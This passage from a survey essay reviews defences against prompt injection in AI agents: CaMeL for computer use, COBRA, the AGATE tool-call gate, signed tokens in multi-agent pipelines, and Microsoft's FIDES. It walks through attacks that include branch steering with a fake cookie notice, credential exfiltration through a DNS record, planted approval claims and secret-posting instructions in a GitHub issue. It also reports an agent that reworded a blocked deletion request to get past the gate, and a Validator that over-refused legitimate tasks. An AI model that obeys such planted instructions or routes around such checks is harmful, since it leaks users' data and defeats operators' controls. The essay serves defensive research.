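People should answer more carefully when they are asked fewer questions, and this may be the strongest practical argument for labels. But Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only on tasks without an attack, and they assume that a person reviewing a malicious action would stop it. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through. Endorsement also makes mistakes more serious. If the email with ten chores contains a hidden eleventh instruction, a user who endorses the email has approved that instruction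 too. Prudentia therefore depends on users reading what they endorse, whereas approving the chores one at a time would give them another chance to notice the extra one.

### Plans that branch on untrusted data

A fixed plan protects less when it contains many choices. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Two of CaMeL's designers worked on it. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

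At each branch, an isolated model checks the screen, for example to see whether a cookie notice is visible. An attacker can display an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The isolated model returns its position, and the agent, still following its plan, clicks to dismiss it and opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it succeeded despite their attempts to detect it by inspecting the page's code or using a second model. They had left out CaMeL's data policies because it is hard to judge a click with a policy, since the same action might log the user in or delete a file depending on where it lands.

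The design also reduced performance and used more tokens. The paper reports that it retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure for the same tasks was 28%. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A similar version of FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

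*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) responds to this problem. Its system, COBRA, adds constraints to the branches of a plan and is meant to withdraw permissions once the agent moves to another branch. COBRA blocked every attack in the paper's benchmark. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded. These results are good evidence that the protections work against the attacks they were designed for and that a trusted plan alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that COBRA would stop attackers who study it and adapt.

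### AGATE: checks at the tool call

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's planning unchanged and adds a gate just before its software runs a tool. In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the public directory that connects website names to servers. The value is actually the server's access credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it there. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, so a check of either step alone would miss the harm in combining them.

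AGATE keeps records of permissions, sources and repeated actions. Permissions come from the operator's settings or from an approval that the agent's software received from the user. Each approval covers one exact request in one session and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To track sources, AGATE stores fingerprints of short stretches of text the agent has read, along with where the text came from. It also records which targets the agent has already acted on, so it can require new approval for repeats.

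Before a tool call, the gate checks that a permission covers the request. It then compares the outgoing text with the stored fingerprints to see if the text contains material the policy bars from that destination. The gate makes this decision without a language model. In the DNS example, it could recognize the credential.

The permission record lets AGATE distinguish an approval from a claim of approval. In one test, a planted memory file claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The gate refused the refund because no real approval existed. But the permission check blocked it only because the operator had not already allowed the refund tool. When the researchers broadly allowed 22 tools, the permission check no longer blocked calls to them, and only the check on sources remained.

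The paper's 153 attack-chain records come from agents running without the gate, so they don't show how often it would block an attack. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs in a batch whose text made it fairly visible, and in 23 of 52 runs in a batch with routine wording. The two batches used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the difference.

The closest thing to a test of blocking comes from 12 business scenarios. On OpenCode, where the gate could only record what happened, the agent made a call matching the attacker's target in all 12. On DeepSeek Harness, where the gate could block calls, the agent made a matching call in two. This is encouraging, but the platforms also differ in other ways. Matching calls are also not always harmful, and one of the two on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message to the right person.

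The other was a real bypass. The gate refused a request that involved permanently deleting emails, the agent rewrote the details, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. Models reword text all the time, so a defense that looks for copied text is easy to evade, even by accident. FIDES is more robust because it treats anything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, however much the wording has changed, but it therefore restricts many more actions.

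AGATE still raised many false alarms. It refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five came from legitimate reuse of text, two came from mistaken matches between file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The researchers removed four other false alarms by no longer scanning the parts of a request that merely describe or justify it. They didn't measure how often a refusal made the task fail or how much the gate slows a running agent.

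The gate also can't detect what happens after a request leaves. In an earlier deployment on OpenClaw, the system did not record an effect that appeared about 25 seconds after the tool had finished. Any check on the agent's side has the same limit when a remote service passes data on.

### Signed permissions when an agent is compromised

An agent that passes work to other agents may also have to prove that someone approved the work. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this with four agents. A Supervisor hands out a task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of emails. The Executor can require a signed, single-use token tied to the exact task. It can also consult a separate policy that lists which actions may affect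 which resources.

The researchers replaced the Validator with a malicious routine that approved everything. With this compromised Validator, the Executor carried out every unsafe task when there were no protections, and none when both the token and the policy were in place.

They then tested the two protections separately, against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, but the token alone stopped none, because a valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved the action. Similarly, PyPI accepted the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 because they were uploaded with a valid but stolen token. Signed tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key and prevent anyone from reusing an old approval, but the study didn't test those cases.

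The policy's perfect score is less impressive because, in the main tests, the researchers derived the policy from the same answers they used to grade the results. They also wrote a separate list of permitted actions, which agreed with the answers on all 60 tasks, but they had written the tasks too. The policy checks only the type of action and the resources involved, so a compromised Validator could presumably still approve a harmful use of a permitted action, such as deleting the wrong email from a mailbox where deletion is allowed.

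In another attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The Validator never approved an unsafe task as a result, but it became overly cautious and rejected 49% of legitimate tasks. A filter that removed claims of approval reduced this to 7%. The filter also led the Validator to approve 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor's independent checks stopped them, which made the filter safer to use. These results come from one model and a fairly obvious forgery, so the percentages may not apply to other systems.

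### Deployments in 2026

Microsoft released FIDES on May 20, 2026, as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an attack similar to the one Khan described against Cline. A stranger opens a GitHub issue containing instructions to read a project's secrets and post them as a public comment. The model may follow them and read the secrets, and FIDES then labels the model's context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks the user about it.

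GitHub Copilot's command-line tool also has experimental support, though only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server, which can attach labels to its results. Developers have to turn these features on, and neither article reports how many have done so or how the features have performed against real attackers.

Someone also has to supply the labels. Agent Framework treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public by default, though Microsoft is considering a stricter default. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. This is a reasonable first guess, but a private repository can easily contain a library or skill that someone copied from a stranger.

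For other MCP servers, Microsoft offers an open-source gateway that adds labels. For each tool, a developer must describe the structure of its output, write a function that assigns the labels, and write or choose a policy. This is a lot of work for a directory of over 950 servers. Microsoft suggests that developers could instead derive rules from the annotations that servers give their own tools, such as read-only. But those annotations are only hints, and a dishonest server could mislabel its tools to get them approved.

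FIDES and Prudentia also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't account for malicious tool descriptions. A malicious skill poses a similar problem. If the software labels the skill's text as trusted, the attacker's instructions pass the checks. If it labels the text as untrusted, the agent can't follow the skill for anything consequential, which defeats the purpose of many skills.

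EchoLeak is a useful test case because the data left through an image in Copilot's answer. As tested, FIDES checks tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. Its designers say the policies can cover answers too. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels, but that rule would have missed EchoLeak because the image address pointed to an approved Microsoft service.

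Even an answer that leaks nothing can mislead the person who reads it. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the isolated model return an empty summary, so the user might never learn about the other messages. A false airline helpline number can do harm without any tool call after the search, because the user may call it once the agent repeats it. Even if the software correctly labels the number as untrusted, the label helps only if the user sees and understands it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval prompts show where data came from and how far to trust it, but they leave the design of these prompts to future work. Answers could show the same information.
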